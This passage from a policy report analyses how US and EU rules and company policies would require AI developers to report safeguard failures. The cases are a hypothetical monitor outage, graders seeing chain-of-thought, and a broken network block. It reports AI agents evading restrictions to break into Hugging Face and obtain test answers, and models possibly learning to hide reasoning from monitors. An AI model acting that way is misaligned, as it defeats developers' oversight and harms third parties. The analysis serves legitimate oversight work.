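The first question is whether the agents deceived anyone. They got past restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company that set it. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and OpenAI's first account did not establish whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The agents' message board, which OpenAI described in August, supports the argument that they subverted controls more than it supports a finding of deception, because OpenAI's staff had seen the board in use.

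The breach also happened during an evaluation, which would exclude it if OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit this behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI probably had not. The test measured how well agents could exploit software in a controlled environment, and its design did not include an attack on a real company.

They consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Someone arguing for a report could answer that the statute lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as ways a catastrophe could happen, and that the agents had done both on a small scale. But the statute requires a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and one break-in is weak evidence of such an increase.

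So the breach was arguably not reportable, and a company could have defended saying nothing about it. Only California's law was in force at the time. If that law covered the breach, OpenAI had until about 4 August to file a report. OpenAI published an account on 21 July, well within that period, with far more information than the form would have required. But a web post is not a filing with the Office of Emergency Services, and because filings are exempt from public-records disclosure, outsiders cannot readily check whether OpenAI made one.

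Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until someone investigates. A reporting duty that depends on the answers will miss incidents while their importance is still unclear, which is when a regulator could learn most from them. These questions don't arise in the constant case, because no model did anything.

### Other duties under SB 53

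SB 53 has several provisions that do not depend on an incident, and some could reach the constant case.

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Illinois requires similar summaries. If the faulty monitor also covered the company's own staff and agents, and the company reassessed the risk after finding the gap, the next summary should include the reassessment. But the duty applies only to assessments a company has made, so a company that fixed the monitor without reassessing the risk would have nothing new to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind can reward companies for assessing less.

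SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A large developer must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework either. Both prohibitions exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. How they apply to the constant case depends on dates:

| When the company says both monitors cover all traffic | Likely position under SB 53 |
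|---|---|
| Before the update | True when made |
| During the six weeks, without knowing of the gap | False, but probably exempt if the company had reasonable grounds |
| After discovery, about the six weeks in question | False and no longer in good faith |
| The original report stays online without a correction | Unclear |

The last row is the most likely in practice. The monitor works again, so a general description of two monitors is now accurate, and SB 53 does not expressly require the company to correct an old report. But a reader who relied on the report during the six weeks would have been wrong about the protection in place. The company could also argue that the gap was not material because the second monitor covered it, though that argument is weaker if the published report relied on having two monitors.

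A large developer must also publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If the developer commits in its framework to having two monitors read all traffic, a gap in either monitor's coverage is a breach. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In this case the law penalises the gap but doesn't require anyone to report it, which gives the developer some reason to keep quiet.

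Employees can disclose what a developer does not report. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found the broken monitor by chance might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer instead. Under either law, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe there was a danger or violation, and a repaired monitor with a working backup may not provide it.

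Illinois will require independent safety audits of frontier developers starting in January 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor who compared the safety report with the monitoring logs might well notice six weeks of missing entries.

### The wording that legislators dropped

Earlier bills explicitly covered failed safeguards. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers to report an "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours. A critical failure of technical or administrative controls would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm such as mass casualties, even if nobody was injured and no model misbehaved.

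An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would also have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certification reports and publish summaries of its findings. The legislature removed the division before the final vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He did not single out the phrase about failed controls, but the veto kept it from becoming law.

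When the state tried again with SB 53 in 2025, the bill did not list failed controls as critical safety incidents. Legislators weakened the bill in other ways as it progressed. One version would have required yearly audits, beginning in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed act has no such requirement. A later analysis by the same committee lists further changes, including narrower definitions and new exemptions.

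The phrase lasted longer in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered the critical failure of any technical or administrative control, if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also covered a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, which would have made the Hugging Face breach much easier to classify. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to model it on California's law, and the 2026 amendments replaced New York's list with California's. The phrase was dropped because the two states wanted matching laws, which gave developers a single definition to follow.

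The old wording might not have covered the constant case. A monitor is a technical control, and a company that did the calculation above would struggle to deny that a dangerous request had become more likely to get through. It could still deny that the failure was "critical", since a second monitor was running and nine-tenths of the traffic was unaffected. Its defence would have been much weaker if both monitors had been off. The earlier bills would almost certainly have covered that case, but current law does not.

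### Europe: incident reports and model reports

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones on the European market, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

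The code's chapter on safety and security has separate commitments for incidents and for the documents in which a developer argues that its model is safe enough. For serious incidents, the time allowed for a first report depends on the kind of harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
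| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The constant case involves none of these. The Hugging Face breach comes much closer, because the code covers a serious cybersecurity breach even without deception or a link to catastrophe. However, the EU's duties apply to models on its market, and one of the two models in the breach was unreleased, so it is uncertain whether they applied.

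Under the other commitment, a company that has signed the code must give the AI Office a model report before releasing a model. The report, which is close to a safety case, must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, describe the safeguards, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the company later has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it must update the report. The code's examples include near misses and any sign that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

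That could include the constant case. The company told the AI Office that two monitors covered the traffic, but for six weeks this was false for a tenth of the traffic. Whether the case is included depends on how much the justification relied on the first monitor, not on whether an event or harm occurred.

The company probably ought to update the report unless it has since added a check that detects such gaps. It could reasonably reply that the monitor will be working again by the time it finishes an update, making the original description true, and that the second monitor was there in case the first failed. But a justification that relies on two monitors also assumes that staff would notice if one of them stopped. Nobody noticed this failure for six weeks, which undermines that assumption, and repairing the monitor does not restore it.

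"Materially" leaves the first judgement to the company, much as "significantly" does for nuclear operators. A developer can reduce the room for argument in advance by setting a specific threshold in its list of conditions, such as a monitor missing more than 1 per cent of traffic for more than a day.

The company also has longer to complete the update than it would to file an incident report. It must finish within a reasonable time, although it must generally refresh the report on its most capable models at least every six months anyway. The update goes to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

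### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government has so far relied on voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, here just means artificial intelligence. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

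The ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that use such agents may follow them too. One of the two terms they define is an "SI control incident", which occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. This definition is much wider than the state laws' because it doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The Hugging Face breach easily meets it.

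According to the National Law Review, an SI control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident, although an incident was imminent or the operator could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

The constant case cannot be a control incident, because no agent took any action. Whether it is a near-miss depends first on what counts as an event. An update that switched off a monitor on a particular day is arguably an event. The network block in the earlier example never worked because its rule was written incorrectly, so it looks more like a standing condition.

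The outage must also have created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. It did if agents were active on the unmonitored traffic and the monitor would have blocked a forbidden action before it took effect. If the monitor only reads records afterwards, a breakout during the outage would take longer to discover but would be no more likely, at least until an agent learns that nobody is watching. Under these definitions, the constant case could be a near-miss, but a company could also reasonably conclude that it was not.

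The agencies treat an action as instructed if it came from a prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material the model reads) or from a deliberately built-in backdoor. The National Law Review notes that such actions are not the primary cause of a control incident. TechRadar's contributor, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. A gap in monitoring exposes a company to both hostile users and misbehaving agents, but the definition covers only the agents.

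Under the practices, a company that decides to report should first meet any legal duties, then send its account to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. The account should focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why they happened. An outage involves no such actions, so the suggested report would fit it poorly. The practices also call for notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised and, where appropriate, telling the public.

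The guidance is more useful on what to do about the gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies for when controls fail or monitors go down, and should check that monitors and logs work before they restart any agents. The company in the constant case would have paused the affected traffic if it had known about the gap, but it did not know for six weeks, so the advice to test monitors regularly would have helped it more.

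The practices are voluntary but may have legal effects. The National Law Review predicts that they will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. California's SB 53 could give a federal document legal force more directly. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document no longer has to meet California's separate requirements, but it violates state law if it breaks the federal standard. The October practices are unlikely to be designated because they expressly do not offer compliance guidance, but a later federal document could qualify.

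NIST is preparing more guidance. Its bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announces a report on a workshop held that May and lists plans to update NIST's main guide to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that a second part of the guide might cover malfunctions and unintended actions, and that NIST has set no deadlines.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

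In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

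The task force's use of "must" appears to overstate its legal authority. To impose a duty on private companies, a White House body needs a statute, a regulation made under a statute, or a contract. The demand is better understood as political pressure, which may still work on companies that sell to the government and want its goodwill.

At its first formal meeting, a few days after the demand, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process through which developers could report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The government was still building the reporting system when Hoefer described it on 3 November. Congress could add the missing legal requirement for some companies. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

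It is hard to tell whether the constant case falls under the demand, which has no published definition of an incident. Hoefer describes the task force's interest as broad, covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions). These are all actions by a person or a model. A monitor that failed silently is not obviously one of them, so a cautious company would have to ask whether to report it.

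### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has the most specific public timetable. Under the procedure it announced in September 2026, safety and alignment teams sort each suspected case into one of three tracks. According to Fried and Sabin, the company will take up to six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and up to 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may issue a notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

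The procedure covers misbehaviour by models, and all six cases OpenAI published with it involved something a model had done. An employee could flag the constant case, and OpenAI says it favours transparency when an incident's importance is uncertain, but the case may not qualify because no model misbehaved. OpenAI's disclosure about its graders shows that it will sometimes report a faulty safeguard anyway, but it did so voluntarily, for one weakness and with no deadline.

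Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, calls for regular risk reports. Anthropic has used these reports and its system cards to disclose its own errors with graders. A risk report is a natural place to disclose the constant case, because the company argues there that its safeguards are adequate. However, readers might not learn of a six-week gap until the next report. Anthropic has acted faster on events, and it told the government about the visa applications itself.

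Companies can also report weaknesses to one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a voluntary agreement that the industry body's members signed in March 2025. The Forum first tested sharing among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may share information about vulnerabilities and weaknesses, threats, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve their own monitoring.

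The constant case could count as a weakness, although the Forum's examples are all ways of attacking a model or bypassing its safeguards. Other members would learn most from it if they used the same monitoring software or released updates in the same way. The Forum says sharing led to concrete improvements in its first year but gives no examples.

It also argues that near misses and precursors generally belong in voluntary channels, because companies will share less if a frank conversation with a competitor can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, and aviation supports part of it, since pilots reported more once the agency receiving their reports could not punish them. But the Forum represents companies that would have to comply with a wider reporting duty. Its channel also excludes the public and has so far operated only among members, so readers of the safety report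 would learn nothing from it.

If a large developer includes a voluntary promise in the framework that California requires, it must keep that promise or risk a penalty. This would apply, for example, if it included OpenAI's deadlines or a promise to disclose monitor outages. The table therefore lists a policy as voluntary only if it is not part of such a framework.

| Source | What triggers it | Recipient and timing | Does it reach the constant case? |
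|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
| California, New York and Illinois: incident reports | Critical safety incident | State authorities; 15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two from January 2027 | No, with or without the second monitor |
| California: internal-use summaries | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; normally every three months | Possibly, if the monitor covered internal use and the company reassessed the risk |
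| California: ban on misleading statements | A materially false or misleading safety claim | No report required | Yes, if the company knowingly denies the gap and it is material |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | Serious harm or, under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |
| **Voluntary to join, but a way to comply with binding law** | | | |
| EU code: model report updates | Material damage to the safety justification | AI Office; within a reasonable time | Probably, if the justification relied on both monitors |
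| **Voluntary** | | | |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Control incident or near-miss | NIST and NSA; no fixed deadline | Arguably, as a near-miss |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | "Incidents" involving a developer's models | Federal officials; "immediately" | Unclear |
| OpenAI's disclosure procedure | Misbehaviour by a model | The public; 6 or 12 business days, or longer for complex cases | Probably not |
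| Anthropic's risk reports | Regular publication | The public; in the next report | Possibly |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | A weakness, threat or dangerous capability | Other members; ongoing | Possibly |

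## What should AI developers have to report, to whom and how soon?

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. A monitor that goes silent while its backup still works is even further below that threshold. Most proposed rules respond to that breach and similar ones, so they mainly concern what agents did. They may not cover a weakness that no agent has used, depending on what triggers the duty to report.

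### What reformers and the industry propose

The officials' view appears in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation GovAI in September 2026. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

GovAI wants lawmakers to make near-miss reports mandatory and to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and carry out a repair plan, and someone would check that they had. Governments would also pilot a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties or liability for companies that report in good faith.

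No agent is known to have tried to get past the broken network block, so a duty to report near misses would not cover it unless legislators also required developers to report faulty safeguards.

Preserved data may matter even more for such weaknesses than for break-ins, because there is no victim with records of its own. In the hypothetical outage, an update switched off one of two monitors for a tenth of the traffic, and nobody noticed for six weeks. If the company deletes its traffic records after 30 days, records from the first 12 days of the outage would be gone by then. With complete records, it could run the repaired monitor on all the traffic the monitor had skipped and find most of what got through. But the company would have to keep users' conversations for longer, which is a privacy risk.

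Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, would base the reporting trigger on what information would most change a government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Their candidates include unexpected information, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures. A network block that isn't working is a safety failure, so it could qualify even if it led to no incident.

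Each developer would have to guess what its government does not yet know, so Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the list by regulation and drop kinds of event that have become well understood. OpenAI has used similar reasoning. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be true, but when a company alone decides that some behaviour is familiar, nobody outside can disagree until an outsider happens to discover the behaviour.

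Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report more kinds of events but would reduce the paperwork in return. Companies could send many of the reports periodically, and the law could let them anonymise and combine cases. Only a small set of severe incidents would need a rapid response, and they think even events like the Hugging Face breach may allow a more relaxed timetable. If a full report would interfere with repairs, a company could send a simple notice first.

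The Frontier Model Forum wants a narrower duty, with mandatory reports tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories" and most near misses left to voluntary sharing. One of its reasons is that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. Another is that companies would interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports. The second reason is a strong objection to a trigger as open as "what would change a government's view", but a much weaker one to a list of specific failures.

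There is little public evidence of how well voluntary sharing works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, said the implementation and use of the Forum's sharing agreement were unclear.

At least one Forum member, OpenAI, wants to go beyond voluntary sharing. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory federal rules on reporting serious incidents. He also wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security controls their models have bypassed to reach protected systems or confidential information. This duty would apply only after such a breach, so it would not cover a latent weakness. OpenAI is still working out which other incidents to include. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company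 is preparing proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

A harm threshold has advantages that its critics tend to overlook. If a company doesn't report harm, a victim can come forward, and courts have long experience of deciding whether somebody suffered damage. Companies also don't have to hand over evidence against themselves for faults that hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena reply that the government would learn little from a law limited to massive harm that it would not learn anyway. Both sides can be right if some reporting duties are heavier than others. Arnold and Llerena themselves would keep the narrow categories for the more onerous disclosures. An independent investigation, which can occupy a company for months, seems a good example. A one-page notice takes far less work, so it needs less justification.

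### Four triggers compared

A harm trigger requires a report only after damage occurs, while an event trigger also covers near misses. The NRC's safety-function criterion for nuclear plants also covers any condition that could have prevented a safety function from being carried out, even if that function was never needed. A fourth option is to require a report when a claim in the developer's safety case turns out to be false.

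| Discovery | Harm | Event | Loss of a safety function | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two monitors off for a tenth of the traffic | None known | None known | No, since the second monitor did the same job | Yes |
| Both monitors off for that tenth | None known | None known | Yes | Yes |
| Graders saw the chain of thought | None known | None known | Uncertain | Yes, if the developer had claimed they could not |
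| Network block found broken before any test | No | No | No | Only if the developer had already claimed that it worked |
| Hugging Face breach | Depends on the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if OpenAI had written down its assumption that the agents were offline |

The first two rows show how the last two triggers differ in practice. Under a safety-function trigger, the company doesn't have to report because the backup worked. It must still report under a false-claim trigger, because it said that two monitors were reading the traffic, which was untrue for six weeks.

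The false-claim trigger also risks producing reports with little bearing on safety, the problem that led the NRC to drop its similar design-basis criterion in 2000. A safety case may contain hundreds of statements, and some will be slightly wrong at any time. A developer and its regulator would need to agree beforehand how wrong a claim must be to require a report. Makers of autonomous vehicles have a method for setting this threshold.

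### Safety performance indicators

Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, the car industry's first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles, in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard's 281 pages concern the quality of the manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe, and do not prescribe a technology or a test.

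Safety performance indicators (SPIs) connect a safety case, the argument that a vehicle is safe, to what happens on the road. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measurement, a threshold, and a link to one claim in the safety case. A measurement that meets the threshold supports the claim, while one that doesn't is called an SPI violation and means that the claim is false. An indicator can meet its threshold for a long time before a violation occurs, so somebody has to keep measuring after the vehicle goes into service.

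An AI developer could write indicators for the safeguards in the earlier cases. The thresholds here are invented.

| Claim in the safety case | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The first monitor reads all traffic | Share of each hour's requests that appear in the monitor's log | At least 99.9% |
| Graders cannot see the chain of thought | Share of grader inputs that contain the model's reasoning | At most 0.1% |
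| Test machines cannot reach the internet | Staged attempts to open an outside connection before each test | None succeeds |

During the outage, the first measurement would have dropped to 90 per cent, and staff would have learned of the problem within about an hour instead of six weeks. The third measurement would have shown that the block wasn't working before any agent ran behind it. OpenAI's automatic search for exposed reasoning resembles the second, but the company first ran it after the affected training had finished.

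A reporting duty can start from the date of a violation, even when there is no event. Indicators could also provide numerical thresholds for the conditions that the EU code requires a model report to list.

However, an indicator can be true even when the safeguard is useless. A monitor that reads every request but detects none of the dangerous ones would pass the first check in the table. The company would need a second indicator for the miss rate, based on staged attempts that resemble what a determined agent or user might try.

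Developers might also make vaguer claims. If they had to report whenever a claim proved false, their lawyers would soon prefer claims that are hard to falsify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard", and it is hard to think of a measurement that would disprove this. It also states that network and cloud perimeters cut the whole research cluster off from the internet, which a single successful connection would disprove. To prevent a shift towards vague claims, someone other than the developer would have to approve the claims and thresholds in advance, much as an independent verifier checks an offshore operator's critical equipment.

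### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, something close to a list of testable claims, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would move safety cases back into development, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. OpenAI treats a full safety case as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

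The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the guidelines. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Developers should attack their own sandboxes, and every service a model could touch during training, to find gaps before a model does. They should store agents' records where nobody can alter them, such as in write-once storage. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

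Several of these would be easy to turn into indicators, and the one about graders is the claim that turned out to be false at two companies. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to a monitor outage in a released product.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. The next month, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed extending the idea to the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, the focus would be on how well people can monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce this and what part governments would play.

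A demonstration like this is valid only while its claims are true. Suppose a regulator lets a company pass the first level because monitors can read its model's reasoning, and the company then discovers that graders had scored that reasoning during training. The regulator would have approved the model on a false premise and would need to know this before considering the next one.

### An illustrative rule with three tiers

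A rule based on only one of the four triggers would miss something. A false claim can be trivial, and the loss of a safety function can be urgent even if nobody made a claim about it. The rule below combines all four, drawing on the proposals above and on practice in other industries. No organisation has proposed it in this form, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Deadline |
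|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Every fault in a listed safeguard, including faults found before use | Five working days after discovery |
| Periodic summary to the regulator | Any fault that made a claim to the public or a regulator false beyond its agreed threshold while the hazard was present, plus a count of all other log entries | Every three months |
| Prompt notice to the regulator | Any fault that meets one of the four conditions below | A short notice 72 hours after discovery and a fuller account within 30 days |

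A developer would owe a prompt notice if:

- no independent, tested safeguard remained while the hazard was present;
- only one such safeguard remained, for more than 30 days;
- a single cause disabled two or more safeguards, or the developer could not rule this out within 72 hours;
- other developers may have the same fault because they use the same software, supplier or training method.

A fault should be reported outside the log if it made a claim in a public safety report false, because readers who believed the claim have an interest in the correction even if the danger was small. A fault that meets one of the four conditions needs a notice even if the developer never mentioned the safeguard to anyone. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the rule by publishing less.

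Under the first two conditions, a backup counts only if the developer has tested it against realistic attempts with the first safeguard switched off. The reason for this requirement is failures like that of NASA's second O-ring. It is harsh on companies that have never tested their backups, but they can run the tests without anyone's permission.

Critics of mandatory reporting point out that a company can have fewer faults to report by testing less. Counting exposure from the last check the safeguard passed, unless evidence shows that the fault began later, can weaken the incentive to do so. Under this rule, a developer that tests its network block every week never has more than seven days to count, while one that has never tested it must count from the first day. The frequent tester will find more faults, but most of them will only have to be logged, not reported.

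The NRC's guidance generally dates a fault found in a routine test from its discovery, which gives plants less reason to investigate when it began than counting from the last check would. But counting from the last check will sometimes include weeks in which a company's safeguard was working.

A developer might also run checks so easy that the safeguard always passes. Each check has to actually test the safeguard, for example by trying to open an outside connection. Arnold and Llerena suggest a related protection, in which the law sets minimum requirements for risk assessments so that a company cannot avoid reporting by doing a careless assessment or none.

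Trivial reports would probably not overwhelm regulators. Suppose a developer lists 50 safeguards and finds two faults a year in each, making 100 log entries. If a fifth of these faults made a claim false, the regulator would read about five descriptions a quarter. If 4 in 100 met a condition for prompt notice, it would receive four notices a year from that company and 40 from ten such companies. The NRC screened about four times that many event reports from nuclear plants in 2024.

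These inputs are guesses, and nobody knows how often AI safeguards fail. If faults were ten times as common, the regulator would receive 400 notices a year, which could well be too many for a new office. It could then lengthen the 30-day limit or move some kinds of fault into the summary. It could do this quickly if legislators had given it the power to adjust the rule. The objection would be much stronger against a duty to send in the whole log.

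### A partial monitor outage

The company in the hypothetical outage had cited both monitors in its safety report, so it should at least report the fault in its next summary. Whether it should also send a prompt notice depends on which traffic the first monitor skipped.

The gap lasted 42 days, which is over the limit, but it affected only a tenth of the traffic. If the update made the monitor skip requests at random, the exposure was equivalent to 4.2 days of all traffic, and the summary is enough. If it skipped the same tenth throughout, for example everybody in one country, the company should send a notice. Only one monitor checked those users' requests for six weeks, and any of them seeking dangerous help could have kept trying until something got through.

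The company should also send a report if it had never tested the second monitor alone, or if it could not show within 72 hours that the update had left the second monitor intact. The same outage can therefore belong in either of two tiers, depending on what the company knows about the second monitor. This makes the rule harder to apply than a simple list, but the company needs that information anyway to know how much danger it was in.

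### Graders that saw the chain of thought

This fault would need a prompt notice for two reasons. First, a model that learns to leave things out of its reasoning weakens every monitor and later investigation that relies on that reasoning, and a developer could hardly rule out such a common cause of failure in three days. Second, the training method is widespread, and Anthropic and OpenAI both made the mistake, so a third company may have too.

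OpenAI published its account together with experiments on whether the exposure had done any damage. A 72-hour notice would probably have come before most of that work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have finished their analysis. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it later withdrew part of its first explanation of its connected test machines. The notice should therefore contain only what staff can read from their records, which is which models were affected, how many attempts the graders scored with the reasoning visible, and when. The explanation can wait for the 30-day account, or longer if the company says what it still has to find out.

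The share of affected attempts is especially useful to other developers because it helps them decide how many grader inputs to check. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, it was 1.5 per cent. Someone who reads 100 random grader inputs has about a 22 per cent chance of missing a fault that rare, but reading 300 reduces the chance to about 1 per cent. A company that learned only that "some graders" had been exposed might stop at 100 and wrongly conclude that its own training was unaffected.

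Under the illustrative 0.1 per cent threshold, the larger of Anthropic's two technical errors, at about 8 per cent, would need a notice, and the smaller, at below 0.01 per cent, would go in the log. A regulator could reasonably choose a lower threshold, since a model might learn something even from rare exposures during a very long training run.

The exposure also continues after the grader is repaired, because the affected model keeps whatever it learned. The developer should count the exposure as ongoing until it retires the model or has good evidence that the training did no damage. The monitor outage, by contrast, ended when the company switched the monitor back on.

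### A broken network block found before use

Suppose the engineer had tried to open an outside connection before the first agent ran, and found the wrong entry then. No hazard was present, so the exposure time is zero, and the fault goes in the log even if a draft safety report already described the block as working. If the engineer instead finds it after three months of tests, the company must give prompt notice, because it had at most one working safeguard for much longer than 30 days.

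These outcomes differ greatly, even though both discoveries are of the same wrong line. The difference gives a company good reason to check its safeguards before relying on them, when faults are easiest to fix. The lenient outcome could be a mistake only if the fault exists elsewhere, so the log entry should record where staff searched for it. If they find the same line on machines that are already running agents, that is a separate discovery with its own exposure time.

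The origin of the fault could also change the result. If the wrong entry came from a supplier's template, other developers may be running agents behind the same faulty block, so the fourth condition applies even though the first company was never in danger. That company should also tell the supplier, as OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's server software.

### Protecting companies that report

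A company's lawyers may advise against any written notice because it could become evidence in a lawsuit. They have some reason to worry, since OpenAI received a subpoena in the week of its Hugging Face report. In California, if a company promised two monitors in its safety framework and then reports a gap in one, it is in effect reporting its own violation.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. Under a narrow safe harbour, nobody could use the notice as evidence, and the regulator would waive the penalty for the fault it revealed, but anyone harmed could still sue and prove the same facts from the company's records. A broad safe harbour would prevent lawsuits over the fault altogether.

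The narrow version of the protection does the public little harm while a weakness is latent, since nobody has been hurt, but it can do harm later. Suppose a developer reports that a block isn't working, does nothing, and three months later an agent escapes and damages another company's server. That company will want to use the notice as proof that the developer knew. The protection should therefore lapse if the developer misses the repair date it gave or repeats a claim it knows to be false.

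Another objection is that a company could neglect its safeguards and avoid penalties by reporting the resulting failures whenever it found them. The regulator could reduce this risk by waiving the penalty only the first time a given cause appears. A second outage from the same kind of untested update would then carry the normal penalty, even if the company reported it promptly.

GovAI recommends a pilot, which would help show whether developers report more when they have this protection. The number of notices alone would be poor evidence, because it could rise if systems became more dangerous or if developers became more candid. Inspectors could instead compare a sample of developers' logs with their notices, both before and after the pilot began.

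IAPS also suggests a kind of bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting framework and get back in instalments for taking part in good faith. With a deposit of $10 million and a return of $2 million at the end of each year, a company caught hiding a fault in the third year would lose $6 million. Unlike a fine, the bond would already have been paid when the fault was discovered. But someone would have to judge good faith, and a deposit that a large developer would pay voluntarily may be too small to influence its behaviour.

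### Regulator, third party, peers and public

Learning and enforcement require different things of a reporting system, so Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both may require separate systems. A developer would then report the same discovery in several documents, each with the information its reader needs.

| Recipient | What it should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which claim was false, since when, what protection remained, and the repair date | 72 hours after discovery, or in the quarterly summary |
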